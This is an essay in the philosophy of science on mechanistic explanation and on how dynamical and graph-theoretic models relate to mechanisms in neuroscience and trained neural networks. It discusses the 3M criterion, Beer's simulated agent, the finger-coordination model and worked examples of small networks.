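# Mechanisms and the formal tools that describe them in explanations of neural networks

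## What a mechanism is, and how one system can be described in several ways

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces some phenomenon, as the ions and channels of a nerve cell produce its electrical pulses. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and shows how their activity produces the phenomenon. Around 2000, a group of philosophers known as the "new mechanists" argued that biologists and neuroscientists often explain things this way. Researchers on artificial neural networks have since adopted the word, and those in mechanistic interpretability look for the mechanisms inside trained networks.

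A trained network is an odd thing to treat as a mechanism, because what the researcher has is mathematics, a long list of numbers and a rule for combining them. The obvious ways to describe it are formal tools such as dynamical systems theory, which represents how a system's state changes over time, and graph theory, which represents which things connect to which. Philosophers disagree on whether such descriptions explain anything by themselves, or only when they describe a mechanism.

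### Phenomenon, components, activities and organisation

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Much of the later debate starts from this definition. Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* uses a looser one, in which the entities and activities are "organized such that they exhibit the phenomenon to be explained". This wording does not mention regularity, which many philosophers now prefer to leave out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), they wanted to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly.

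The standard example is the action potential, the brief pulse by which a nerve cell signals. Here the phenomenon is a pattern of change in the voltage across the cell's membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. During the pulse, the voltage rises rapidly to roughly +35 millivolts and then drops below its resting value, and for a short while the cell is harder to excite. Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that characterising the phenomenon requires more than describing this curve. One also has to know when the pulse fails (the poison tetrodotoxin prevents it by blocking the flow of sodium) and how it varies with, for instance, the diameter of the cell.

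The components are the parts whose activity contributes to the pulse: sodium ions, potassium ions, and the protein channels that let each kind through the membrane. A nerve cell also contains DNA, which makes no difference to the shape of the pulse and so is no component of this mechanism, although it sits inside the same cell. Craver's test for relevance runs in both directions. Block the sodium channels, and the voltage no longer rises as it did; inject current to make the cell fire, and the conductance of the channels changes. (Some writers count activities as components too, and Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, lists the competing vocabularies. It is simpler to keep "component" for the parts and "activity" for what they do.)

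Machamer and colleagues describe one activity at the molecular level. Part of the sodium channel is a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein with evenly spaced positive charges. As a positive change in voltage spreads along the membrane, it repels those charges, which turns the corkscrew and opens a pore that lets sodium ions into the cell. Each step causes the next. For Craver, this distinguishes an activity from a mere sequence of events, because if an activity links X to Y, one can change Y by changing X. Roosters crow before dawn, for example, but changing when they crow does not affect when dawn comes.

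Organisation is the arrangement of the components in space, time and causal influence. Sodium channels crowd together where a neuron's cell body meets its outgoing fibre, and their location matters, as do when they open and how long they stay open. Swapping the parts of a mechanism will usually stop it working, whereas swapping the grains in a heap of sand doesn't change the heap's weight.

Machamer and colleagues observe that biologists stop breaking a mechanism down when they reach whatever their field treats as unproblematic. The opening of a channel is one activity in the mechanism of the nerve pulse, and it has its own mechanism in the protein, but few neurobiologists continue down to quantum physics.

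### Discovering a mechanism and describing it

Zednik, in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, distinguishes between discovering a mechanism and describing it. Discovering a mechanism means finding out which components, activities and organisation are responsible for a phenomenon. Describing it means representing them in words, drawings, animations or equations, so that a reader can see that they produce the phenomenon and, ideally, how. Scientists may do both at once, and when they try to draw a mechanism they often find a gap in their knowledge that requires more laboratory work.

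Formal tools are used in both jobs. One of Zednik's cases of discovery concerns *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a small worm whose 302 neurons biologists have mapped completely. Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer wanted to know which of these neurons steer the worm towards the source of a chemical. They began with a graph of 274 neurons that might matter, and used earlier experiments to narrow the sensory and motor neurons to one type of each. They then removed the intermediate neurons that had few connections or no direct link to a sensory or motor neuron. The few that remained matched the neurons that other researchers had identified by destroying cells and watching the worm. Nobody had built this agreement into the procedure, so it is decent evidence. The remaining neurons are still only candidates, though, because a map of connections doesn't show what each neuron does.

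To illustrate description, Zednik uses a simulated creature that Beer built in 2003. Its brain is a network of 14 artificial neurons, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned until the creature caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. Sixteen equations completely describe the brain, the body and the falling object, but someone can read them all and still not know why the creature scans from side to side before committing to catch or avoid the object.

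Beer therefore regrouped the system into two larger components, the embodied brain and the environment. For every relative position of creature and object, he worked out the sideways velocity at which the creature would eventually settle if its visual input stayed frozen. A map of these velocities explains the scanning. The creature reverses when it lingers in a region where the settled velocity is opposite to its current motion, and overshoots when it crosses such a region too quickly. Beer could predict how changing these regions, by altering the network's parameters, would affect which objects the creature classified correctly. One can intervene on this mathematical description, and Zednik counts it as a description of a mechanism.

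Adele Abrahamsen and William Bechtel wrote in 2006 that equations are the wrong format for describing mechanisms, since they specify neither a mechanism's parts nor how the parts are organised. Zednik answers that a variable can stand for a property of a part just as well as a drawing can. That seems right, but it leaves open which equations do stand for parts. Craver and David Kaplan later made standing for parts the test of an explanatory model, which they called model-to-mechanism mapping (3M).

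A description can also be incomplete, as in a mechanism sketch, which leaves some components or activities unspecified. Craver warns that verbs such as "encode" and "process" can make such a gap look like a finding.

### State spaces and graphs

A state space has one axis for each variable needed to describe a system at an instant, so a single point represents the system's whole state. A swinging pendulum needs two variables, its angle and its speed, so its state space is a plane. The point moves over time, and a differential equation gives its direction and speed at every possible position.

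A fixed point is a state where that motion is zero. It is stable, and called an attractor, if nearby states move towards it, as with a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl. At a saddle, nearby states approach along some directions and depart along others. A marble balanced at the top of a mountain pass would roll back to the middle if nudged towards either peak, but down into the valley if nudged along the road through the pass. A dynamical explanation accounts for a system's behaviour using properties such as where its fixed points lie and which of them are stable.

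A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Edges may have a direction and a weight, and the whole graph can be written as a table of numbers with one row and one column for each node. Properties such as how many edges a node has, how many steps separate two nodes, and whether the nodes fall into clusters don't depend on what the nodes are. Two neurons that suppress each other can have the same graph as two species that suppress each other. A topological explanation uses only the pattern of connections, so it would apply equally to both pairs.

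### What a trained network is

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Designers usually arrange the units in layers, with the activations of one layer feeding the next. A training procedure, rather than the designers, sets the weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. The designers may not know how the trained network does its task.

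In a recurrent network, activations feed back into the units that produced them, so the network's next state depends on its current one. A state space with one axis for each unit naturally describes such a network. Most of today's language models are transformers, which have a different design. A transformer splits a text into short pieces and keeps a list of activations for each piece, which it updates layer by layer. Its attention heads carry information between the pieces. For each piece, a head in a language model computes how much weight to give that piece and each earlier one, then passes along a weighted mixture of information from them.

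Units, weights and attention heads often make poor components for explaining a network because, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), these structural parts frequently have no intelligible role. Many researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that represent some property of the input. A feature may be spread over many units, as a direction in the space of their activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that a network can be divided into features in more than one way, so features taken as mechanisms are underdetermined. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

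### A memory made of two units

A network of two units is enough to show how these descriptions relate. Call the activations x₁ and x₂, and let the units inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(−2x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + tanh(−2x₁)

The −x term makes each activation decay towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The fixed curve is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weight of −2 makes each unit push the other in the direction opposite to its own activation.

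A wiring diagram of the pair shows two units, two inhibitory connections and what each unit does with its input. This is enough to work out how the pair stores information. If a brief signal pushes x₁ above zero, unit 1 drives unit 2 below zero. Unit 2's negative activation times a negative weight then gives unit 1 a positive input, so both units keep their signs after the signal ends. A signal of the opposite sign leaves both signs reversed, so the pair can store one bit.

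The graph has two nodes and two directed edges, each with weight −2. The two negative signs multiply to a positive one, so the loop reinforces itself. Without the weights, the graph does not determine whether the pair has a memory. With weights of −0.5, the edges would be the same but every state would fade to zero; the memory appears only when the strength of the connections exceeds 1. *Analysis of structure and dynamics in three-neuron motifs* (2018) reports something similar for networks of three neurons. The distance between two networks in wiring correlated only very weakly with the distance between them in behaviour.

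In the state space, a plane with axes x₁ and x₂, the pair has exactly three fixed points. Two are stable, at about (0.96, −0.96) and (−0.96, 0.96), and these attractors are the stored states. The third, at (0, 0), is a saddle. Near it, tanh(2x) is approximately 2x, so the difference x₁ − x₂, which measures the imbalance between the units, grows at a rate equal to its size, while the sum x₁ + x₂, which measures the activation they share, shrinks at a rate three times its size. States on the side of the line x₁ = x₂ where x₁ is larger end at (0.96, −0.96), and states on the other side end at (−0.96, 0.96).

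Both attractors lie on the line x₁ = −x₂, and a state that starts on this line never leaves it. One variable is enough there. Write y for x₁, so that x₂ is −y, and both equations turn into the same one:

dy/dt = −y + tanh(2y)

This equation also exactly describes a single unit that excites itself with weight 2. That unit has no partner and no inhibition, but it has the same resting values, 0.96 and −0.96, and approaches them at the same speed, so the equation fits two different mechanisms. Craver makes the general point with a pendulum. One formula relates the pendulum's length to its period and is consistent with either causing the other, but in fact the length determines the period and not the reverse.

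A fair contest between the two mechanisms needs a rival with two units as well. Let unit 1 excite itself with weight 2 and inhibit unit 2 with weight −2, while unit 2 sends nothing back:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(2x₁)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + tanh(−2x₁)

This network has the same two attractors and a saddle in the same place, and it obeys the same reduced equation along the line x₁ = −x₂. As long as the state stays on that line, an experimenter cannot tell which network is being recorded, even with a perfect recording of both units.

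Suppose each network is in the state (0.96, −0.96) and we cut the connection from unit 1 to unit 2. In the mutually inhibiting pair, unit 2 loses its input and decays, and unit 1, which depended on unit 2, decays after it. Five time units later, x₂ is about −0.006 and x₁ is about 0.07. After ten, both are within a thousandth of zero, so the network no longer stores the bit. In the rival network, unit 2 decays in the same way, but unit 1 stays at 0.96 permanently.

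The choice of connection matters because removing the loop by which unit 1 excites itself would also erase the rival's memory. Knowing only that a cut destroyed the stored state would therefore not distinguish the two mechanisms. Pushing the state off the line can distinguish them without cutting anything. From (0.5, 0.5), the mutually inhibiting pair goes to zero, while the rival goes to (0.96, −0.96). The two systems have different two-variable equations, and the difference disappears only when the description is reduced to one variable.

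Neuroscientists face a version of this problem in the circuit that holds the eyes still after a glance. A short burst of activity signals how fast the eye should move, and the circuit must convert this burst into steady firing that keeps the eye where it landed. *Different roles for ipsilateral positive feedback and commissural inhibitory networks* (Inagaki and Hirata, 2015) names two candidates: positive feedback among neurons on the same side of the brain, and inhibition between the two sides. The eye can rest at many angles, so the standard model has a line of fixed points, whereas the two-unit memory has two attractors. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) showed that there is "a plethora of such models", which differ in their balance of excitation and inhibition.

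*Different Activation Mechanisms of Excitatory Networks in the Rat Oculomotor Integrators* reports that when researchers damaged the inhibitory connections between the two sides of the circuit in monkeys, the circuit could hold a position for a much shorter time. It also reports that excitation among neighbouring neurons in rats dies away sooner than the eye drifts back, so local excitation may not be enough by itself. Both findings support counting inhibition as a component, but they do not rule out excitation as another. A lesion in a monkey's brainstem is also much less precise than deleting one term from an equation.

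## The view that a formal model explains only by describing a mechanism

Many of the new mechanists hold that a formal model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that it describes the mechanism that produces it. David Kaplan and Carl Craver gave this view its standard form in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of a mechanism, and that without this mapping the model just redescribes the phenomenon.

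### The two clauses of 3M

They call their requirement model-to-mechanism mapping (3M). It has two clauses, which Cao and Yamins (2021) quote in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* before proposing a revision. Clause (a) requires the model's variables to correspond to components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism that "produces, maintains, or underlies the phenomenon". Clause (b) requires the dependencies among those variables to correspond to causal relations among the components.

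The two-unit memory shows why both clauses matter. Its full equations meet both, because x₁ and x₂ stand for the two units, and each weight of −2 stands for a connection by which one unit inhibits the other. In the reduced equation, dy/dt = −y + tanh(2y), the variable y still stands for something real, the activation of unit 1, so the equation largely meets clause (a). But the term tanh(2y) represents a unit exciting itself, which neither unit in the pair does, so the equation fails clause (b) for this network. The same equation meets clause (b) for a single self-exciting unit, so whether an equation meets 3M depends on which system it is used to describe.

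Kaplan and Craver want such a strict requirement because a model can predict accurately without explaining. They argue against a view they call "predictivism". As Gervais describes it, predictivists think a dynamical model explains because one can infer a system's future states from certain regularities and its earlier conditions. The idea goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the conditions that came before. On this "covering-law" account, an explanation is a prediction that one could have made in advance. A standard objection is that a falling barometer predicts a storm rather well but does not explain it.

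Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the action potential reproduced the voltage curve of the nerve pulse and much else. They had tentatively considered how the membrane let ions through, but warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. Craver uses their model to illustrate how a model can be useful without explaining. It may summarise data, sketch an explanation with gaps in it, or conjecture how a mechanism could possibly work. On his reading, the equations were a sketch until later researchers found the ion channels. Kaplan, in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, makes the same distinction for computational models generally, between those that explain and those that only describe or predict accurately.

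Arnon Levy, also a mechanist, reads the case differently. He thinks Hodgkin and Huxley's model explains partly because it leaves out molecular detail, such as the ion channels. So even people who agree that explanations describe mechanisms disagree about how much of the mechanism a model may omit.

### Two fingers and one equation

Kaplan and Craver's best-known example of a model that fails 3M concerns a simple experiment in which a person wags both index fingers from side to side at the same pace. Two patterns are easy to keep up. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers mirror each other, both pointing inward and then both outward. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If the person speeds up beyond a certain pace, the anti-phase pattern breaks down and the fingers slip into the in-phase one. Slowing down again doesn't bring the anti-phase pattern back.

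Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a model of this in 1985, and *Movement Coordination* (2009) calls it probably the most extensively tested quantitative model in human movement behaviour. It has one variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. In-phase movement is φ = 0 and anti-phase movement is φ = 180°, or π radians. The equation is

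dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive and the ratio b/a corresponds to the inverse of the fingers' frequency. Faster wagging therefore means a smaller b/a.

Both patterns are fixed points at every speed, since sin φ and sin 2φ are zero at 0 and at π. What changes is their stability. Suppose the fingers are close to anti-phase, with φ = π + ε for some small deviation ε. Then sin φ is approximately −ε and sin 2φ is approximately 2ε, which gives

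dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

If 4b is larger than a, the deviation shrinks and the fingers return to anti-phase, but if 4b is smaller, the deviation grows. Anti-phase movement therefore becomes unstable when b/a falls below 1/4. The same calculation near φ = 0 gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, where the coefficient of ε is negative for any positive a and b, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed.

The equation also describes what happens before the switch. While b/a is above 1/4, there are two more fixed points, where cos φ = −a/4b, and both are unstable. They mark the edges of the region from which the fingers return to anti-phase. With a fixed at 1 and b = 1, this region extends about 76° on either side of anti-phase, and a small deviation shrinks at a rate of 3. At b = 0.3, the region has narrowed to about 34° on either side and the rate has dropped to 0.2, so the fingers recover fifteen times more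 slowly. At b = 0.25, the edges meet at anti-phase, which loses its stability. Below that value, any small deviation takes the fingers to the in-phase pattern. They stay there when the pace drops again, because the in-phase pattern has remained stable throughout.

This is a good model by most standards. It describes the switch, the failure to switch back, and the time the fingers need to recover from a nudge. Kaplan and Craver accept this but deny that the model explains the switch. Relative phase and frequency describe the finger movements, which are the phenomenon to be explained, and nothing in the equation stands for a muscle, a nerve or a region of the brain. The equation also weakens the anti-phase pattern by assuming that b/a falls as the fingers speed up, so it doesn't explain why moving faster has that effect on a human nervous system.

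Defenders of the model of finger coordination often point out that it covers more than the recorded movements. One can use it to predict what would happen if an experimenter pushed a finger out of step, which a mere summary of data would not allow. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, thinks this reply does not address the critics' concern. He cites Craver's point that an explanation shows why the relations in such a model hold, and so reveals the conditions under which they might fail. The model applies to systems that behave as coupled oscillators, but one cannot tell from the equation which systems do.

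*Movement Coordination* reports that researchers have extended the model to an arm and a leg, to a limb and a metronome, and even to two different people. Kelso regards this generality as a strength, since the model then captures a principle of pattern formation that holds "regardless of what elements are involved". A mechanist can see it as a weakness, because two people moving in time with each other share no nerves, so whatever keeps them together cannot be all that links two fingers on one body. The model also fails to cover human walking, though it covers some animal gaits, and finding out why requires knowledge of the mechanisms.

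There is a better reply available. Clause (a) allows variables to stand for organisational features, and the timing of two moving parts relative to each other looks like one. If so, φ does correspond to something in the mechanism. I think this shows that the first clause is easier to satisfy than Kaplan and Craver's example suggests, but it doesn't help with the second. The sine terms would still have to correspond to causal relations among components, and all they give is the net effect of whatever joins the fingers. (Haken, Kelso and Bunz could derive the equation from two coupled oscillators, but a coupling term fitted to finger movements doesn't identify what does the coupling.)

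Kelso and others later modeled the brain activity behind coordinated movement. Mechanists see this as a sign that dynamicists want mechanisms too, but some dynamicists reject that account of their work. Others object to 3M itself. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, and Mazviita Chirimuuta argue that some models in neuroscience explain without meeting it.

### A dynamical model that does describe a mechanism

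Zednik offers two dynamical models as counterexamples to the view that dynamical systems theory is good for describing behaviour but bad for describing mechanisms. He thinks philosophers came to this view because they kept using the finger model as their example. He agrees that the finger model fits the covering-law pattern, but denies that it is typical of dynamical models.

One is Esther Thelen and colleagues' 2001 model of a mistake that infants make. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A, then hides it at place B in full view, and infants between about seven and twelve months old still reach for A. The model represents the planning of a reach as a field of activation, with one point for every location the infant might reach to. When the activation at some point crosses a threshold, the model reaches there. The field's input is a sum of three terms:

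S = S(task) + S(specific) + S(memory)

These stand for the unchanging layout of the task, the cue on the present trial, and the trace left by earlier reaches. Another parameter controls how strongly points on the field excite or inhibit their neighbours, and changing it reproduces the difference between younger and older infants. Zednik reads the three inputs as activities in a mechanism for reaching. He calls the result a mechanism sketch, because Thelen and colleagues could only speculate about where in the brain such a field might be. This seems a fair description, but the model still falls somewhat short of 3M, because splitting the input into three terms is only a hypothesis about the mechanism until someone finds what carries each term.

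The other example is Beer's simulated creature, which catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Here nobody has to speculate about the parts. Seven of the sixteen coupled equations describe sensory neurons, five describe the neurons between sensing and movement, and two describe motor neurons. The remaining two give the creature's horizontal position x and the object's height y:

dx/dt = 5[σ(s₁₃ + θ₁₃) − σ(s₁₄ + θ₁₄)]

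dy/dt = −3

The symbols s₁₃ and s₁₄ are the states of the two motor neurons, each θ is a fixed number, and σ is a function that maps its input into a limited range. The creature's sideways velocity is five times the difference between its two motor outputs, and the object falls at a constant speed.

These sixteen equations meet both clauses of 3M about as well as any model could, because Beer's creature consists of nothing else. But in his later paper on heuristics, Zednik calls their description "not particularly insightful". The equations leave the creature's scanning as puzzling as before, which he attributes to the level of description. Physiologists explain the circulation of the blood in terms of organs and tissues, and a complete and correct list of molecules would not improve their explanation.

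This is consistent with Kaplan and Craver's claim that a model explains *only if* it maps onto a mechanism, since they need not say that every model that does so is illuminating. But it does mean that a model can map perfectly onto a mechanism and still not help its readers understand it. The same might well be true of the equations of a trained network, which are also exact and complete.

Beer regroups these same equations into the embodied brain (the first fourteen) and the environment (the last two). The brain affects the environment through the motor neurons, which move the creature, and the environment affects the brain because the creature's position relative to the object determines what it sees. Beer describes what the brain does with the velocity field, a map of the velocities the creature would settle into if its view stayed frozen. To describe what the environment does, he drew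 the creature's actual paths over the map, showing how its movement changes what it sees next.

The combined picture can be used to predict the effects of interventions. Shrinking the central region of the map makes the creature avoid objects more often, including circles that it should catch. Enlarging that region into its surroundings makes the creature catch objects more often. Zednik thinks this meets Craver's own standard that a description of a mechanism should be "potentially exploitable for the purposes of manipulation and control".

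The brain's neurons can in turn explain what it does. Beer computed separate velocity fields for four of the five intermediate neurons (the fifth seems to play no significant role) and added them up. The sum was close to the field for the whole brain but didn't match it exactly, because the neurons' contributions to movement don't simply add. This lower-level analysis explains why the brain responds as it does to a given position, but it doesn't explain the scanning, which also depends on how movement changes the creature's view.

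On Zednik's account, part of the mechanism lies outside the creature. Bechtel prefers to locate the mechanisms of mental phenomena in the mind or brain, and would presumably count the falling object as part of the background. Zednik relies on Craver's rule that a mechanism includes everything relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else. By that rule, the environment is part of the mechanism if the phenomenon is scanning, though the brain would be enough if the phenomenon were only the conversion of visual input into movement.

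Some philosophers had thought that no explanation of this kind was possible for a system like Beer's, because the brain and the environment influence each other at every moment, which makes it hard to identify what each contributes. By Herbert Simon's criterion, which measures how strongly parts interact, the system can't be divided into components at all. Beer avoided this problem by imagining the interaction stopped, with the creature's view frozen, and finding the velocities at which the creature would settle. In a real trial the view never stays frozen for long, so the creature never reaches most of these velocities. They are still useful because its actual velocity is always heading towards them.

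Zednik leaves open whether Beer's methods will work on larger and more realistic systems. One reason they might not is that larger velocity fields are hard to read. Two numbers, x and y, fix the state of this environment, so its velocity field can be drawn on paper. An environment that needs a thousand numbers would also have a velocity field, but nobody could look at it and see where the creature will turn round.

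### What equations add to a diagram

Mechanists have disagreed about whether equations such as Beer's can describe a mechanism. Abrahamsen and Bechtel held in 2006 that such equations have the wrong format. In 2010 they gave mathematics a larger role in what they called dynamic mechanistic explanation. The researcher first identifies the parts, their activities and their organisation, and then uses a mathematical model to find out how the whole mechanism behaves over time.

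One example is the daily clock of the fruit fly. The fly's cells copy a gene called *per* into messenger RNA, which they use to make a protein called PER, and PER then suppresses the gene. Production stops as PER builds up and starts again as PER breaks down. This description fits a rhythm that dies out after a few swings as well as one that continues, so it doesn't explain why the fly's clock keeps going.

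A stripped-down model shows how little the story settles. Let M be the amount of messenger RNA and P the amount of protein:

dM/dt = f(P) − M

dP/dt = M − P

Here f(P) is the rate at which the cell copies the gene, and it falls as P rises. Suppose that near the fixed point f falls with a slope of −k. A small disturbance then swings back and forth, but the swings always shrink at a rate of 1, however large k is. This loop cannot keep time. Now add one step, so that the protein must first change into a second form, Q, and only Q suppresses the gene:

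dM/dt = f(Q) − M

dP/dt = M − P

dQ/dt = P − Q

With this extra step, the swings grow whenever k is greater than 8, and the loop can settle into a lasting rhythm. Both versions fit the description "a gene whose product suppresses it", and tracing the arrows won't reveal which one keeps oscillating.

In 1995, Albert Goldbeter answered this question for the fly by using a more realistic model to show that the feedback between *per* and its protein could produce a stable rhythm and not just a fading one. According to Zednik, Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat such models as aids to understanding a mechanism whose parts and organisation biologists have already established by other means. The equations serve to analyse the mechanism that the biologists have described.

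Zednik accepts that equations played this role in explaining the fly's clock, but not that they are limited to it. He compares mathematics to English, since either can represent a mechanism, a law of nature or a neighbour's pet, depending on how people interpret it. With Beer's creature, the dynamical analysis itself identifies the activities of the two components, and there is no earlier diagram for it to complement.

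Kaplan went further in 2015, arguing that dynamical explanations in general are best understood as mechanistic, and that the mathematics explains to the extent that it reveals how activities in a mechanism unfold in time. He also thought that Zednik had read Bechtel and Abrahamsen too narrowly. He may be right, because describing a mechanism and analysing it are hard to separate in practice. Goldbeter's variables are amounts of messenger RNA and of several forms of PER, and his terms stand for processes such as making the protein and breaking it down. The equations that show the rhythm to be stable therefore also describe the parts, and would do so even if nobody had drawn the diagram first.

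Zednik and Kaplan still disagree about the finger model. Zednik considers it a covering-law explanation, while Kaplan doesn't consider it an explanation at all. Zednik allows that a pluralist can count covering-law explanations as genuine, but he thinks dynamicists who don't take that position need to answer the old objections. To decide whether the model explains, both would look at what the variables stand for rather than at the mathematics alone.

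### How much detail a model needs

In later work, quoted by Cao and Yamins, Kaplan and Craver say that a complete account includes "all and only the factors" relevant to the contrast one wants explained. An account of why a nerve cell fires rather than staying silent, for example, includes the sodium channels and leaves out the DNA, while a different contrast would call for different factors. This standard is more selective than the view critics have attributed to Kaplan and Craver, that a model always explains more when it maps onto more of the mechanism.

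Levy and Bechtel argued in 2013 that an explanation sometimes needs little description of even the relevant components. Mechanists had always said that organisation matters, but they tended to describe it by giving details of the parts. Levy and Bechtel argued that scientists can often explain best with one important kind of organisation, the pattern of causal connections, by ignoring those details and representing the pattern as a graph. Their examples are network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur throughout a network, such as the network by which a cell's genes regulate one another.

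The feed-forward loop is a motif with three nodes. Gene X activates gene Y, and X and Y both act on gene Z. Suppose that Z switches on only when X is active *and* there is enough of Y's protein. When a signal activates X at time zero, the protein starts to accumulate:

Y(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

Here the cell makes the protein at rate β and loses it at rate α, so the amount rises towards a maximum of β/α. If Z requires half that maximum to switch on, the delay is ln 2/α, or about 0.69/α. A signal that ends sooner never switches Z on. When a longer signal ends, Z switches off at once, because it requires X as well as Y.

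Shmoolik Mangan, Alon Zaslaver and Uri Alon tested this in 2003 on such a loop in the genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. The genes responded with a delay when the signal came on and without one when it went off, as the model predicts.

This explanation needs almost no detail about the molecules. The delay would follow in the same way if X, Y and Z were neurons or parts of an electronic device. Levy and Bechtel nevertheless count the explanation as mechanistic, since the edges stand for causal influences and the graph describes how the components of a real mechanism are organised. The explanation does have to include how Z combines its inputs, because circuits with the same three arrows can behave differently. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, then Z starts at once and keeps going for 0.69/α after the signal ends, which is the opposite pattern. If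 Y suppresses Z instead, a lasting signal produces a single pulse. This example therefore doesn't support the view that the pattern of connections explains on its own, whatever the components do.

So the right amount of detail lies between a bare graph and a full inventory, and Cao and Yamins offer a way of finding it in 3M++, their revision of 3M. They are concerned with artificial networks as models of the brain, in particular of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects by sight. Sceptics object that an artificial unit is very unlike a neuron, since it has no spikes and no chemistry. Cao and Yamins answer that experimenters leave out most of this as well. Neuroscientists who study vision often average a neuron's spikes into a rate, then approximate that rate by applying a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, which is how an artificial unit computes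 its output. If this approximation is wrong about real neurons, many experimental analyses are wrong in the same way.

Their first addition to 3M is that the model must run. Given new inputs of the kind the real system receives, it must produce the behaviour being explained. This rules out some models that are too coarse. For example, a graph of which brain areas connect to which cannot take in a photograph and output the name of an object. The requirement is also stricter for more specific phenomena. A model that matches only people's average accuracy can omit details that matter for modelling their particular mistakes.

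Their second addition is a way to compare the model's internal activity with a brain's. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so even another monkey's brain would fail a test that required a match for each neuron. Cao and Yamins propose first finding what kind of mathematical transformation is needed to predict activity in one animal's brain area from activity in another's. Roughly, a model is similar enough to a brain if the same kind of transformation predicts an animal's activity from the model about as well as from another animal.

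This standard is attractive because it doesn't leave the level of detail to taste, but a model could do well on both additions and still have the wrong causal structure. Take the two-unit memory and its rival, in which unit 1 excites itself and unit 2 follows. Suppose every signal pushes the two units equally hard in opposite directions. Then each network's state stays on the line x₁ = −x₂, and both networks store the same bit after every signal, including signals not tried before. Their activations match unit for unit, so the comparison needs no transformation. As a model of the mutually inhibiting pair, the rival would pass both tests even though it contains a self-exciting connection that the pair lacks.

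Cao and Yamins present their criteria as building on 3M, so clause (b) still applies and the rival still fails it. But one can detect this failure only by cutting a connection or pushing the state off the line x₁ = −x₂.

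## The view that formal models can explain without describing a mechanism

Some philosophers argue that an explanatory model need not represent the components of a mechanism and the causal relations among them. They have made this case for both dynamical models and graphs. Some of their arguments show only that a model can omit most of a mechanism's details, which many mechanists accept. These arguments do not establish the stronger claim that a model can explain without describing any mechanism.

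### Systems whose parts cannot be studied separately

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein, who defend dynamical explanation in cognitive science, argued in 2008 that a model explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts "what would have happened had circumstances been different". Ross, who also defends dynamical models, quotes this argument but sets it aside. She thinks other defenders kept appealing to successful prediction without saying in what other sense the models explain.

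Chemero and Silberstein (2013) argue for this view without relying on prediction. They take mechanistic explanation to require decomposition, which divides a system into parts and its behaviour into simpler activities, and localisation, which assigns each activity to a part. Neither works if the parts influence one another so strongly that what each one does depends on all the others. In such systems, they argue, the pattern of connections and the dynamics on it explain the behaviour.

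In the two-unit memory, for example, neither unit can hold an activation on its own, so someone who studied each one separately would not find a memory.

Zednik (2018), in *Models and Mechanisms in Network Neuroscience*, replies that decomposition and localisation are methods for discovering mechanisms and can fail even when there is a mechanism to discover. This seems right for the two units, since the wiring diagram shows how they jointly store a bit, although neither does so alone.

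James Woodward has raised a harder case, in which a network's behaviour survives changes to any single node or connection as long as the overall pattern stays the same. Suppose that 100 units all excite one another, and themselves, with a weight of 0.02:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + tanh(0.02(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀))

Every unit receives the same input, so their activations converge, and each unit then follows dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x). The network stores one bit by settling at an activation of about 0.958 or −0.958. This memory depends much more on the number of connections than on any single unit. Deleting any one unit changes the resting activations only to 0.956 and −0.956, but deleting 50 units destroys the memory.

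Zednik wants to count such properties as part of a mechanism. He says a feature of the wiring belongs to a mechanism's organisation if changing the feature changes the mechanism's behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the feature. The second condition is too strict for the 100 units, because their weights are fixed and changing their behaviour would not change the wiring. Chemero and Silberstein think that proposals like this make the idea of a mechanism too broad. They accept that scientists explain by intervening on a system, but see no reason why the intervention has to be on a component. Zednik answers that organisation was always part of the definition of a mechanism.

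Zednik has the stronger argument, at least for the 100 units. The number of connections matters because each connection lets one unit drive another. The explanation doesn't describe the individual units, but it still describes causal relations among components.

### Many kinds of neuron, one equation

Ross's own argument holds even for systems that are easy to divide into parts. In 1948, Alan Hodgkin injected current into single crab neurons and sorted them by their response. Class I neurons begin firing at a very low rate and speed up smoothly as the current rises. Class II neurons start at a higher rate that changes little as the current rises. Neuroscientists have since found class I behaviour in crustacean motor neurons, in the rat hippocampus and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex.

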